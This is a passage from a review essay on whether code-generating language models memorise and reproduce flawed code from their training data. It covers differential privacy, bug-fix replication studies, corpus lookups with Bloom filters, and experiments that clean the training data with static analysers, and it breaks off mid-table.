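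Pythia, a family of text models, allows a more direct comparison because its developers trained it both with and without duplicate files. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested both versions on passages of ordinary text and found no clear difference. In the largest pair, the version trained with duplicates completed 72.8% of the passages and the version trained without them completed 71.8%.

This doesn't show that copies are harmless, because the developers removed only duplicate whole files, and repeated passages survived, as they did in CodeParrot's data. The developers also went through the smaller collection about one and a half times to keep the total amount of training the same, which gave each remaining file more influence than a single pass would have. A cleaner test would remove repeated passages and keep the number of passes fixed.

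Removing duplicates would do little to reduce flaws that are common across different programs, such as the 800 wrong age checks in the earlier example.

### Limiting the influence of any one example

Differential privacy is a way of training that limits how much any single example can change the finished model. Researchers developed the idea to protect people whose records are in statistical databases. For language models, the usual method changes ordinary training in four ways:

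1. The training program picks each example for a batch at random.
2. It works out separately how each example would change the model, and scales down any change above a fixed size.
3. It averages these changes and adds random noise before updating the model.
4. It keeps a running account of how much the whole process could reveal about any one example.

The account uses two numbers, *ε* and *δ*. Let *D* and *D′* be training sets that differ by one example, *A* the training process, and *O* any set of possible finished models. Differential privacy guarantees that

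$$\Pr[A(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in O]+\delta$$

When *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is tiny, adding or removing one training example can make any outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely. At *ε* = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at *ε* = 10 it is about 22,000, which is a very weak limit.

If a vulnerable function appears in only one example, the model needs a strong push towards that exact text to memorise it, but the training program scales down the push and hides it in noise. Each of the 800 wrong age checks pushes the model only slightly, but they all push in the same direction, so together they can outweigh the noise.

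Leaving *δ* aside, differential privacy ensures that removing *k* examples at once changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most *e*<sup>*kε*</sup>. For 800 examples and an *ε* of 0.1, that factor is *e*<sup>80</sup>, which is too large to rule anything out. In theory, then, differential privacy should block memorisation of rare text but leave common flaws in place. It also gives little protection against memorisation of a file with hundreds of copies, because each copy counts as a separate example.

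*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* tested the first half of this prediction. The researchers fine-tuned six open models from three families, with 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model four times, once normally and once each at *ε* = 10, 1 and 0.1. The data consisted of 1,346 Python files from 25 popular projects, all created after the newest model came out, so the models could not have trained on them before. The researchers removed exact and near-duplicates.

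They then gave each model the first half of each of 3,000 passages from the training files, sampled five completions per passage, and counted both exact copies and close matches. They left out anything the model could already produce before fine-tuning.

Without differential privacy, the models memorised frequent passages most. The study reports this as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of memorisation change as a feature of the text increases. For frequency, the ratio was 3.17 across broad types of text, such as licences and documentation, and 8.91 across types of code, such as imports and loops. A ratio of 3.17 would raise a 2% chance of memorisation to about 6%. The paper doesn't state how large an increase in frequency the ratios refer to, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

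The researchers measured complexity by how poorly a passage compresses. The ratios for complexity were 0.60 and 0.38, so complex passages were less likely to be memorised than simple ones. A random key is about as complex as text can be, so it probably has to appear many times in the training data before a model memorises it. Nie and colleagues' results for Amazon keys fit this, since the models produced few real keys and mostly repeated an example that programmers share widely.

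Even at *ε* = 10, differential privacy reduced the memorisation rate by about 70% for licences and almost 100% for import statements, but by only about 20% for control flow (loops and conditions). The stricter settings reduced it slightly further.

Models trained with and without differential privacy showed no significant difference in coding ability on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, or on 45 problems the researchers made from the fine-tuning data. At the stricter privacy settings, however, the models became worse at predicting unseen code from the same projects.

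There are two reasons for caution about the result on coding ability. With only six models, the statistical test could have missed a real decline. The models had also learned to program during pre-training, which did not use differential privacy, so a model that learned almost nothing from the 1,346 files would have memorised little and still kept its HumanEval score. The poorer predictions suggest that this happened to some degree. The study therefore doesn't show how well a model would program if its developers used differential privacy from the start.

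The researchers did not check the generated code for bugs or vulnerabilities, so they did not test the second half of the prediction, that common flaws survive. The indirect evidence is mixed. The small drop for control flow fits the idea that general patterns survive, as does an example in which a model kept the format of an email address without reproducing the address. But licences and imports are among the most repetitive text in any project, so in theory they should be the hardest to suppress. Their steep fall suggests that, with so few files, the noise also suppressed common patterns. If so, it might have suppressed common bugs as well.

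A direct test would be to plant one flaw in a single training file and another in hundreds of files, train models with and without differential privacy, and count how often each flaw appears in new programs the models generate.

### Testing for memorisation without the training data

The experiments so far needed either the training data or a good idea of what was in it. Djiré and colleagues tried to do without. As described earlier, they alter a prompt in small steps and look for a sudden drop in performance. If *m<sub>j</sub>* is the model's average score at step *j*, its sensitivity is

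$$\max_j\,(m_j-m_{j+1})$$

Suppose a model scores 0.9 on the original prompt, then 0.85, 0.3 and 0.25 as the changes to the prompt grow. Its sensitivity is 0.55, the largest single drop (from 0.85 to 0.3). A high value suggests that the model relied on the exact wording.

The researchers applied this measure to eight open models, with 7 billion to 33 billion parameters, on 19 sets of test problems. They reworded prompts in English and replaced variable names in code with random ones. They used five levels of change, and the models gave three answers at each level.

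| Task | Usual sensitivity | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | Below 0.4 | StarCoder on APPS, about 0.8 |
| Writing tests | 0.4 to 0.7 | None |
| Repairing bugs | 0.5 to 0.8 | Defects4J, 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Detecting vulnerabilities | 0.4 to 0.8 | CVEFixes, below 0.1 |
| Summarising code | Below 0.3 | None |

StarCoder's training data included two of the test sets, APPS (a set of 10,000 programming problems) and CodeContest. StarCoder's sensitivity stood out on APPS but not in the same way on CodeContest, so the measure seems to have detected one known case of exposure and missed another.

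Defects4J and CVEFixes are more relevant here because they collect real bugs and vulnerabilities with their repairs. Researchers have long suspected that models were trained on them. Djiré and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the models learned general patterns instead of memorising the examples. Another explanation they offer is that a model that has seen an example very many times may still recognise it after small changes, in which case the test would fail where memorisation is strongest.

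The near-zero score for CVEFixes may have an even simpler cause. A model that labelled every program vulnerable, or every program safe, would score zero even if it had learned nothing about vulnerabilities. High scores are ambiguous too, because the task may be hard for the model. The measure is more useful for deciding which test sets to investigate than for estimating how much a model has memorised.

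### How much memorised code is defective?

Much of what models memorise contains no logic that could be faulty. Yang and colleagues classified a random sample of 381 snippets that CodeParrot had memorised, many of which contained several kinds of text. Of these, 216 contained licence or copyright notices and 129 contained import statements. Only 14 contained conditions and 9 contained exception handling, where mistakes are much more likely to matter.

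Those snippets came from an unprompted model, which tends to start at the top of a file, where the licence is. The researchers then gave CodeParrot the first line of a function to complete, which is closer to how programmers use these tools. Of the 381 snippets in this new sample, 33 had conditions and 32 had exception handling, but 222 still had licences.

None of these extraction studies counted how many memorised snippets had bugs or vulnerabilities. The nearest figure is that fewer than 0.1% of the 40,125 snippets contained one of the 25 keys that Yang and colleagues traced, even if each key was in a different snippet. This figure doesn't cover other defects, which are harder to recognise automatically.

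The defect rate of the whole corpus is not a reliable estimate of the defect rate of memorised code, because models are more likely to memorise text with many copies. Jahanshahi and Mockus's audit suggests that a known fix exists for about 3% of files in The Stack v2, but that rate may not hold for widely copied code. Such code may have fewer bugs because more people have used it, or more known bugs because copies often miss later fixes.

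Researchers could measure the rate by applying the same audit to memorised snippets, checking whether a later version of the source file fixed the lines the model repeats. Experiments that start from known bugs avoid part of this problem because the flawed line and its correction are both on record.

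## Does having seen a bug make a model more likely to write it?

A bug-fix pair is a buggy line of code together with the corrected line that replaced it. Researchers test a model by giving it the code that comes before the line and checking which version it writes. If bugs in the output come from bugs in the training corpus, a model should write the buggy version more often when the corpus contained it. The first two major studies of this kind did not examine the corpus, but a third did.

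### Models often write the known bug

*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) used ManySStuBs4J, a collection of one-statement bugs from 1,000 popular Java projects. Typical examples are a wrong variable name or a missing argument. The researchers removed duplicates and left out fixes that came with other changes, because those changes might have given away the answer. That left 16,899 pairs of buggy and corrected statements. Each model wrote one completion per pair, which counted as a match only if it contained the whole buggy or corrected statement.

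The larger of two versions of Codex, the OpenAI model then behind GitHub Copilot, wrote the known bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times, a ratio of 1.96. In the remaining 10,180 cases it wrote something else, which was usually wrong too. Programmers had made all the fixes by February 2019, so the current version of each project should have had the correct line when OpenAI collected Codex's training data in 2020 or later, although old copies may have survived elsewhere.

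Other models wrote fewer known bugs for each fix. The ratio was 1.94 for the smallest CodeGen model and 1.30 for the largest, which has 16 billion parameters. The largest wrote 16% more of the known bugs than the smallest, but 72% more of the fixes.

The ratio also changed with the prompt. When Jesse and colleagues added automatically generated comments above the line, Codex's ratio fell to 1.03. Those comments were based partly on the corrected line, so they may have hinted at the answer. But even comments based on the buggy line lowered the ratio to 1.56. Codex's training data was the same throughout, so the original ratio of nearly two to one can't directly measure how often each version appeared in that data.

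### What an identical line can show

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, made a stronger claim about memorisation. They gave seven models the code before each of 546 defects from Defects4J and compared the first line each model wrote with the buggy line and the fixed line. If it matched neither exactly, they classified it by which one it was more similar to, or discarded it if it resembled neither. They did not run the code, so a "buggy completion" in this study is a line that looks more like the buggy line than the fixed one.

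They report that, on average, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical bug. But in their detailed results, the seven models' percentages average 36.7%, and pooling all the completions gives 39.8%, or 415 exact copies out of 1,043 buggy completions. The models also wrote the exact fix more often than the exact bug, 495 times against 415.

Of GPT-4o's 546 completions, 152 (27.84%) were identical to the historical bug and another 32 were close to it, so exact copies made up 82.61% of its 184 buggy completions. In places, the paper wrongly gives 27.84% as the share of GPT-4o's buggy completions that were exact copies.

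The calculation that gives 82.61% for bugs gives 85% for fixes, so the 82.61% is weaker evidence that GPT-4o memorises bugs than it sounds. GPT-4o wrote 151 exact fixes and only 26 lines that were close to the fix but not identical. On these tasks, it tended to write either the known buggy line or the known fix exactly, or something quite different.

One of Guo and colleagues' examples shows why an exact match is weak evidence of memorisation. A program needs to compare two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, and the buggy line sets `iterator2` to `p1.getPathIterator(null)` when it should use `p2`. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. It may have memorised the file, but a programmer who copied the line for `iterator1` and forgot to change `p1` to `p2` would also make this mistake, and so might a model that had never seen the file. Most of the line is easy to predict from the code above it, so the match depends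 mainly on the choice between `p1` and `p2`, both of which are already in the program.

Bug-fix tests also use much shorter passages than most tests of memorisation. The median statement in ManySStuBs4J is 25 tokens long, while the extraction tests described earlier usually required 50 tokens to match. A longer match can be much stronger evidence of memorisation. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) gave a CodeGen model the start of a function from Defects4J, and it reproduced the next twelve lines exactly, including the programmer's comments.

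Ramos and colleagues found that The Stack contained 80% of the projects in the Defects4J benchmark. The CodeGen model correctly predicted 82% of five-token sequences in the benchmark's files, 34 percentage points more than in new projects. The much newer Llama 3.1 showed few signs of memorisation. However, Ramos and colleagues checked the training data for whole projects, not particular lines, and tested the models only on the fixed files. Their results suggest that some models had memorised parts of Defects4J, but not that they had memorised the bugs.

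Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemma-7B on ConDefects, a collection of faults from October 2021 to September 2023 that models were less likely to have trained on:

| Model and test set | Exact fix | Exact bug | Exact copies as a share of buggy completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Defects4J | 27.7% | 27.8% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o, ConDefects | 11.2% | 6.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-7B, Defects4J | 6.2% | 3.3% | 15.0% |
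| Gemma-7B, ConDefects | 7.6% | 5.9% | 19.4% |

GPT-4o's rates for both bugs and fixes were much higher on Defects4J, the older set, than on ConDefects. The most likely explanation is that it had memorised some of both from Defects4J. If ConDefects were simply harder to match exactly, Gemma-7B's rates should have fallen as well, but they rose slightly.

### Looking up both versions in the corpus

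In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan and colleagues took the 16,899 pairs that Jesse and colleagues had used and checked whether each version was in The Stack v2. They then tested models trained on that collection: three sizes of StarCoder2, Mellum-4B from the software company JetBrains, and SmolLM3 from the AI company Hugging Face. Mellum-4B and SmolLM3 had also trained on other data.

Searching 68 terabytes for more than 30,000 snippets would be slow. Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, introduced a compact record of a corpus that makes such searches almost instant. It works in three steps:

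1. The software cuts each file into consecutive pieces of 50 characters.
2. For each piece, it calculates several positions in a very long row of zeros and ones, and sets those positions to 1. It does not store the text.
3. To look up a snippet, it takes every run of 50 characters in the snippet, calculates the positions for that run, and checks whether they are all 1.

This structure is called a Bloom filter. If any position for a run is still 0, that run is not one of the stored pieces. If all its positions are 1, it probably is one, though other pieces may have set those positions by chance. The filter for The Stack v2 is 90 gigabytes and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

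A snippet must have at least 99 characters for the search to be reliable. A 50-character snippet might start in the middle of one stored piece and end in the middle of the next, and the search would then miss it. A passage of 99 characters always contains at least one complete piece, wherever the cuts fall. Most of the buggy statements were shorter than this, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues added surrounding code on both sides to reach 99. (They call the units tokens, but each is a single character, and spaces and line breaks do not count.)

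The search divided the pairs into four groups:

| In The Stack v2 | Pairs | Share | Average number of commits before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |

Some of the 2,169 pairs in the table's "both" group may belong in one of the groups below it. The bug and the fix often differ by only a few characters, and a matching piece may not include them. In a 99-character passage, the middle character is the only one that every 50-character run includes. If the corpus has only the buggy version, and the matching piece covers the first half of the line while the mistake is in the second half, the search may count both versions as found because the fix has the same first half.

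The search can also miss a bug that is common elsewhere. If a buggy statement is shorter than 50 characters, every piece that contains it also contains some of the code around it. The corpus might hold the same statement in hundreds of other programs, but the search would find only the copies with the same surrounding code. "Neither version" therefore means only that the search did not find the line in its original setting, and the model may still have seen the same mistake.

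The 0.1% false-positive rate is for a single run of 50 characters, and a 99-character passage contains 50 such runs, so false positives are more common per passage. Between 3% and 5% of passages that are not in the corpus could match by chance, which could put several hundred pairs in the wrong group. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes an earlier use of the tool, adds that the tool does not filter out common or generic code, so even a genuine match may be a coincidence. Random errors are more likely to hide the effect of exposure, because they make the groups more alike, though Al-Kaswan and colleagues worry that false positives could exaggerate it.

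### What the models wrote

Each model wrote five completions per pair at temperature 0.8, and a completion counted only if it matched the bug or the fix exactly. Every model wrote the bug much more often than the fix in all four groups, including the one where the corpus contained neither version.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that exposure made a difference. They measured how often a model wrote the bug at least once in five attempts and never wrote the fix. For StarCoder2, this was most common when the corpus had only the bug, about as common when it had both versions, and least common when it had neither. SmolLM3 wrote fewer bugs and fewer fixes overall, but it also wrote the most bugs when the corpus had only the bug and the fewest when it had neither version.

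Having the fix in the corpus helped much less than having the bug hurt. When the corpus contained only the fix, StarCoder2 wrote the fix modestly more often than when it contained neither version, and SmolLM3 showed little or no improvement. If exact copying were the whole explanation, a fix in the corpus should help about as much as a bug hurts, unless the corpus has more copies of the bugs.

### Scores that follow exposure

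A model may think a line fairly likely without writing it in any of five attempts. Al-Kaswan and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the tokens of the two versions. If a version has *n* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>n</sub>*, its geometric mean is

$$g=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_t\Big)^{1/n}$$

The researchers also used the ordinary average, the lowest and highest single probability, and the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly the probabilities are spread. As a baseline, they checked which version was longer. For StarCoder2-7B, the measures favoured the fix in these shares of pairs:

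| Measure | Only the fix in the corpus | Neither version | Both versions | Only the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 62% | 57% | 51% | 44% |
| Ordinary average | 60% | 54% | 49% | 38% |
| Gini coefficient | 60% | 54% | 48% | 40% |
| Lowest probability | 68% | 76% | 73% | 78% |
| Highest probability | 58% | 63% | 65% | 70% |
| Length (longer version) | 59% | 54% | 53% | 48% |

When the corpus contains only one version, the first three measures favour that version. SmolLM3's geometric mean shows a weaker form of this pattern, favouring the fix in 54% of pairs when only the fix is in the corpus, 56% when neither version is, and 44% when only the bug is. Mellum-4B's published scores are less reliable because they seem to contain copying errors. For example, its geometric mean (*g*) and perplexity disagree, although perplexity is 1/*g*, so both must always favour the same version.

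In every group, the lowest and highest token probabilities are higher for the fix than for the bug. Al-Kaswan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model "knows" the fix should be more probable, even though it often writes the bug. But the chance of writing a line depends on all its tokens. Suppose the tokens of a bug have probabilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, and those of the fix have 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The fix has the higher minimum, but at temperature 1 the model writes the bug 24% of the time and the fix 10%.

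Comparing the lowest token probabilities also seems to exclude many pairs. The buggy and fixed versions often begin with the same tokens, and they tie if the least likely token is one of those. For wrong-number bugs where the corpus has only the fix, the counts for Mellum-4B cover 118 pairs under the geometric mean but only 35 under the lowest probability. The consistent preference for fixes may therefore rest on a minority of the pairs.

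The geometric mean of a version's token probabilities does not directly predict how often a model writes that version, because it adjusts for length. At temperature 1, the chance of writing a version exactly is *g<sup>n</sup>*, where *g* is the geometric mean and *n* is the number of tokens. If *g* is 0.9 for both versions, a model writes a 20-token bug about 12% of the time and a 25-token fix about 7% of the time. Fixes tend to be longer than bugs, which may help to explain why StarCoder2-7B writes more bugs than fixes for pairs with neither version in the corpus, even though its geometric mean favours the fix in 57% of them.

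In the last row of the table, the fix is the longer version in 59% of pairs with only the fix in the corpus and in 48% of pairs with only the bug. This difference doesn't depend on what a model learned, so the groups must contain different kinds of bug, and some of the shift in the other measures could come from that.

### Which bugs resist exposure

The effect of exposure varies greatly between types of bug. The examples here are invented:

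| Type of fix | Example | Which version the models favour |
|---|---|---|
| Different operator | `a > b` becomes `a >= b` | The fix, whichever version is in the corpus |
| Different number | `timeout = 30` becomes `timeout = 60` | Mostly the version in the corpus |
| Looser condition | A check for administrators also accepts owners | Mostly the version in the corpus |
| More arguments | `open(path)` becomes `open(path, mode)` | Mostly the version in the corpus |
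| Added or removed negation | `if (ready)` becomes `if (!ready)` | The bug, even when only the fix is in the corpus |

The largest reported shift is for bugs where the fix changes a number. By geometric mean, Mellum-4B favoured the fix in 87 of 118 pairs (74%) when the corpus had only the fix, but in 56 of 158 (35%) when it had only the bug. This is what we would expect from memorisation. The code before a timeout rarely reveals whether it should be 30 or 60, so a model that has seen one of those values there is much more likely to predict it, as with a leaked key.

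The surrounding code often makes the right operator easier to work out, which may be why a copy of the bug in the corpus makes less difference. The result for negation depends on very few pairs. When only the fix was in the corpus, Mellum-4B favoured the bug in 18 pairs and the fix in 5. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the buggy form may be much more common in code generally.

### Why bugs in the corpus may be different

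Bugs do not enter the training corpus at random. A bug that lasts for years has more time to be copied and to end up in the corpus. It may also have lasted because it looks right, so programmers read past it. A model would be more likely to write a bug that looks right even if it had never seen that particular line.

The pairs with only the buggy version in the corpus had gone through an average of 14,152 commits before the fix, about three times as many as the pairs with neither version. Jesse and colleagues similarly found that the bugs Codex reproduced had lasted for a median of 265 commits, compared with 106 where Codex wrote the fix and 121 where it wrote neither.

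These numbers fit both explanations. Long-lived bugs may have more copies for a model to memorise, or they may be mistakes that both people and models make easily. The means are also hard to interpret because a few very busy projects can inflate them. All of Jesse and colleagues' medians are below 300 commits, while the mean across the same 16,899 pairs is 6,169.

Comparing bugs of the same type, from the same projects and with similar lifetimes, would remove some of this ambiguity. A stronger test would randomly include either the bug or the fix from each pair in the training data, train a model on the result, and check whether the model is more likely to write the version it was trained on.

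### Bug collections contain only the lines people got wrong

Models write more bugs than fixes even when the corpus has neither version, which exposure can't explain. Part of the reason is probably how researchers choose the bug-fix pairs. Every line in a bug-fix dataset is there because a programmer got it wrong, and if the mistake was a natural one for a person to make at that point, a model will often make it too.

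Suppose a corpus has 10,000 similar loops. The correct condition is `i < n` in 9,800 of them and `i <= n` in the other 200. Programmers get half of those 200 wrong by writing `i < n` out of habit, so the corpus has 9,900 loops with `i < n` and 100 with `i <= n`. A model that learns these frequencies, and cannot distinguish the unusual loops from the rest, gives `i < n` a probability of 99%.

A bug-fix dataset would include only the 100 mistakes. On those, at temperature 1, the model writes the bug 99 times for every fix, which makes it look very unreliable. But across all 10,000 loops, its most likely answer is correct 98% of the time.

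The bugs in the corpus contribute almost nothing to this result. If someone corrected all 100 before training, the corpus would have 9,800 loops with `i < n` and 200 with `i <= n`, and the model would still write the bug in 98% of its attempts on the dataset. It would have learned to write `i < n` from the thousands of loops in which `i < n` was right.

Guo and colleagues' results fit this account. They compared each defect with an ordinary line with the same kind of structure, taken from the same file or a later one. Across the seven models, 26.5% of completions for ordinary lines matched the programmer's line exactly, but only 13.0% of those for defects matched the fix. Counting matches with either the bug or the fix raises the figure for defects to 23.8%. The models therefore predicted what a programmer had written about equally well in both cases, but almost half of the matches for defects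 were with the bug.

The test also shows the models only the code before the line, and the reason for the fix may be further down the file or in another file. If nothing in that code shows that the case is unusual, the usual code is a reasonable guess.

Every group consists of lines that someone got wrong, so selection affects the comparison between groups much less than it affects the overall ratio of bugs to fixes. Models write the bug more often when the corpus contains it, and this still needs another explanation, such as memorisation or those bugs having gone unfixed for longer.

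### How much each pathway can explain

The memorisation pathway can account for only a limited share of the bugs in Al-Kaswan and colleagues' test, because the search found the buggy version of only 19% of the pairs. Let *s* be that share, and suppose that having the bug in the corpus makes a model *k* times as likely to write it. The fraction of all the bugs in the output that exposure explains is then

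$$\frac{s(k-1)}{1+s(k-1)}$$

Exposure explains about 16% of the bugs if it doubles the chance of writing a bug, and about 28% if it triples it. These figures would be too high if long-lived bugs are easier to write regardless of exposure, and too low if the search missed many copies.

StarCoder2-7B's scores also suggest that exposure plays a modest role. By geometric mean, the model favours the bug in 43% of pairs with neither version in the corpus and in 56% of pairs with only the bug. Exposure therefore explains at most 13 of the 56 percentage points. Weighting the table's percentages by group size suggests that the search found neither version for about 65% of the pairs in which the model favours the bug.

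Comparing model sizes gives some further evidence against a large role for memorisation. Larger models generally memorise more, but StarCoder2 favoured bugs to a similar extent at 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. This evidence is limited, because a larger model might also memorise more fixes or use the surrounding code better, and either could hide an increase in memorised bugs.

Most of the remaining bugs fit the distribution pathway. Some may come from the same mistake in other programs, which the search would not have found. Others may come from correct code that the model applied in the wrong place, as in the loop example. Al-Kaswan and colleagues did not count similar mistakes across the corpus, so their results don't show how many of the remaining bugs came from flawed examples and how many from sound ones. The shares could also differ for other models and other code. GPT-4o's results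 on Defects4J suggest that memorisation plays a larger part when the test uses well-known bugs that researchers have copied and discussed for years.

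## Does removing flawed code from the training data remove it from the output?

If flawed examples cause flawed output, a model trained without them should write code with fewer flaws. Researchers have tested this by training one copy of a model on a full collection of code and another on a cleaned version. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had to compare bugs that happened to be in the corpus with bugs that were not, and the two groups differed in other ways. A cleaning experiment avoids that problem because the researchers choose each model's training data.

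### Cleaning 4.4 million functions

*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) uses Python functions from The Stack, the smaller predecessor of The Stack v2. Each example pairs a function's English description, name and inputs with its code. The training set contains 4,413,130 functions, and the test set contains 551,641 others.

The static analyser Semgrep scanned the training functions for flaws. Of its 686 rules, 582 concern security, and the rest cover matters such as correctness, good practice and maintainability (how easy the code is to change later). It flagged 219,723 functions (4.98%) and found syntax errors in another 37,253 (0.84%). About a fifth of the flagged functions had a security weakness. The most common breach of good practice was opening a file without stating its text encoding, which can garble the contents on some computers.

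The share of code counted as flawed depends heavily on the rules used to check it. Improta and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different tool, PyLint, flagged between 39% and 97% of functions in three other datasets, largely for bad indentation and long lines.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on all the training functions. They then deleted every function that Semgrep had flagged or found syntactically wrong, and fine-tuned a second copy on the remaining 4,156,154. Each copy went through its data once. Both copies and the original model then wrote a function for each of the 551,641 test descriptions.

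| | Before fine-tuning | After the full data | After the cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged functions | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Total issues | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the training data cut the share of flagged functions by 63%. It did not significantly change how many HumanEval problems the model solved, though 164 problems are too few to detect a modest loss.

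Some types of flaw fell much more than others. Multiplying the total number of issues by the published share of each type gives these approximate counts:

| Type of issue | Before fine-tuning | After the full data | After the cleaned data | Effect of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good practice | 28,600 | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Maintainability | 27,800 | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Security | 5,100 | 5,000 | 2,800 | −45% |
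| Correctness | 1,100 | 1,900 | 1,300 | −32% |

The most serious kinds of flaw decreased least. The correctness figure also covers only a few kinds of bug, because Semgrep had 37 correctness rules, which catch mistakes such as changing a list while looping over it. Semgrep matches patterns, so it can't tell that an age check should use `>=` instead of `>`, and the experiment therefore provides little evidence about ordinary mistakes in a program's logic.

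### Why some flaws survive

The cleaned data had no flagged functions, but the model fine-tuned on it still generated about 11,900 flagged functions. One likely reason is that DeepSeek-Coder had already been pre-trained on two trillion tokens, 87% of them code, and Improta and colleagues had no access to that data. Before any fine-tuning, 7.09% of the functions the model generated had at least one issue. Fine-tuning on cleaned examples made these flaws less common but did not eliminate them.

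Semgrep may also have missed some flaws in the training data. It might detect a dangerous database query written on one line but miss the same query spread over several. The model could learn the flaw from the multi-line version and write it on one line, where Semgrep would flag it.

A third possibility is that the model produces some flaws by itself. After training on the full data, it often left the parentheses off a method call, so the program used the method itself instead of its result. It also wrote `if` statements whose two branches did the same thing. Improta and colleagues report that both flaws are rare in human code. Maintainability issues of all kinds affected about 1% of the training functions, but the model produced almost nine for every 100 functions it wrote.

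Repetition may explain part of that increase, because a model can repeat the same pointless statement many times in one function. Flagged functions had an average of 1.4 issues in the training data and 2.3 in the output. But repetition doesn't explain why deleting so few examples reduced maintainability issues by 71%. If the model had matched the frequencies in its fine-tuning data, these issues would have been much rarer before the deletion.

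### Why syntax errors hardly changed

Syntax errors were more than eight times as common in the output (7.13%) as in the training data (0.84%), so broken training examples can explain only a small part of them. Most of the errors probably occur because the model fails to keep its code consistent with what it wrote earlier, for instance by not closing a bracket that it opened several lines before. Fine-tuning on either dataset halved the error rate, so training on the task helped far more than removing broken examples.

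The distribution pathway also predicts a small improvement. If a model matches the frequencies in its data, removing the 0.84% of functions with syntax errors should lower the error rate by at most 0.84 percentage points, and it fell by 0.45 points. Removing the 4.98% of functions with other flaws lowered their rate by 3.69 points. Both falls were somewhat smaller than the share of flawed functions in the data, but this relationship does not hold for particular types of flaw, such as the maintainability issues.

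The 0.45-point fall may not be an effect of cleaning. Improta and colleagues report that it is statistically significant, but their test does not account for variation between training runs. Training the same model again on the same data gives slightly different results, and they trained only one model on each dataset. They also saved each model at five points during training and used the version with the lowest error on separate data. This was the version saved after 80% of training for the full dataset and the final version for the cleaned one. These differences could plausibly produce a gap of 0.45 points, but are unlikely to produce one of 3.69.

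### The same tool cleaned the data and judged the output

The experiment used Semgrep both to choose which functions to delete and to count the flaws in the output. It therefore shows that a model trained on code that passes Semgrep writes more code that passes Semgrep. How much safer or better that code is depends on how well Semgrep's warnings match real flaws.

False alarms do not seem to be the main problem. Improta and colleagues inspected 400 of Semgrep's reports and judged 97.75% to be correct. Even a correct report can be trivial. In one example, a function converts a vehicle's listing number into a fixed-length code (a hash). The model trained on the full data used MD5, an old method that attackers can defeat, and the model trained on cleaned data used the stronger SHA-256. Semgrep flags MD5 as a security weakness, but nothing in the description suggests that an attacker would care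 about this code.

The check of 400 reports can't show which flaws Semgrep missed, and other evidence suggests that analysers miss a lot. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed 1,080 generated programs by hand. They judged 61% secure, and Semgrep's figure was 60%. But only 65% of Semgrep's reports on individual programs matched the human verdict, which means many of its errors cancelled out in the total. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that analysers flagged only about 5% of the insecure programs in one benchmark, SecEvalPlus. Even in a benchmark that researchers built from analysers' own warnings, the tools missed 6% to 20%.

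Flaws that Semgrep missed could bias the result in either direction. The cleaned data probably still had many insecure functions, so more thorough cleaning might have helped more. But the model may have replaced some flaws Semgrep recognises with others it doesn't, in which case the true improvement is smaller than 63%. Attacking the generated programs, as Santos de Moura and colleagues did, would be a better test because it doesn't depend on the tool that cleaned the data.

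Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, did add human judgement, but their experiment was too small to settle the matter. They used Bandit, a security analyser for Python, to remove 6,965 of 113,811 functions, and trained one copy of CodeT5, an older model, on the full set and another on the cleaned set. They gave both copies the same five prompts, three times each. Neither copy's answers varied between attempts, so the experiment compared only five distinct pairs of programs.

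Most of these programs did not work. When asked for code that runs a command, the model trained on the full data wrote the same two-line check 54 times and never included the command. The only security difference was in a database query, which that model built from raw input and the other model built with safer placeholders. Even the safer query needed repair before it would run. Xia and Alalfi describe their evidence as weak.

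### Correcting flawed code instead of deleting it

The cleaned dataset in Improta and colleagues' experiment was also 5.8% smaller. The reduction in size is unlikely to explain a 63% fall in flagged functions, especially as the model solved almost as many HumanEval problems as before. Deleting the same number of sound functions at random would have tested this directly.

A more important problem, raised earlier, is that deleting flawed code also removes useful examples. Suppose 100 functions open a file, and 60 of them fail to state the encoding. Deleting those 60 leaves only functions that state it, but the model then has 40 examples of opening a file instead of 100. Examples of database queries and system commands may become scarcer in the same way, because code that runs them is more likely to break a security rule.

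In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this by rewriting the flawed code. They looked for code smells, which are signs of poor structure such as confusing names, needlessly complicated logic and functions with too many inputs. SonarQube, another static analyser, found 203,180 instances of the ten most common smells in about 450,000 Python functions. The researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, rewrite the affected code, which reduced the number to 17,075.

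They then fine-tuned three models on the original functions and on the rewritten ones. Each model wrote code for the same 1,000 descriptions, which the researchers had kept out of the training data:

| Model | Smells before fine-tuning | After the original data | After the rewritten data |
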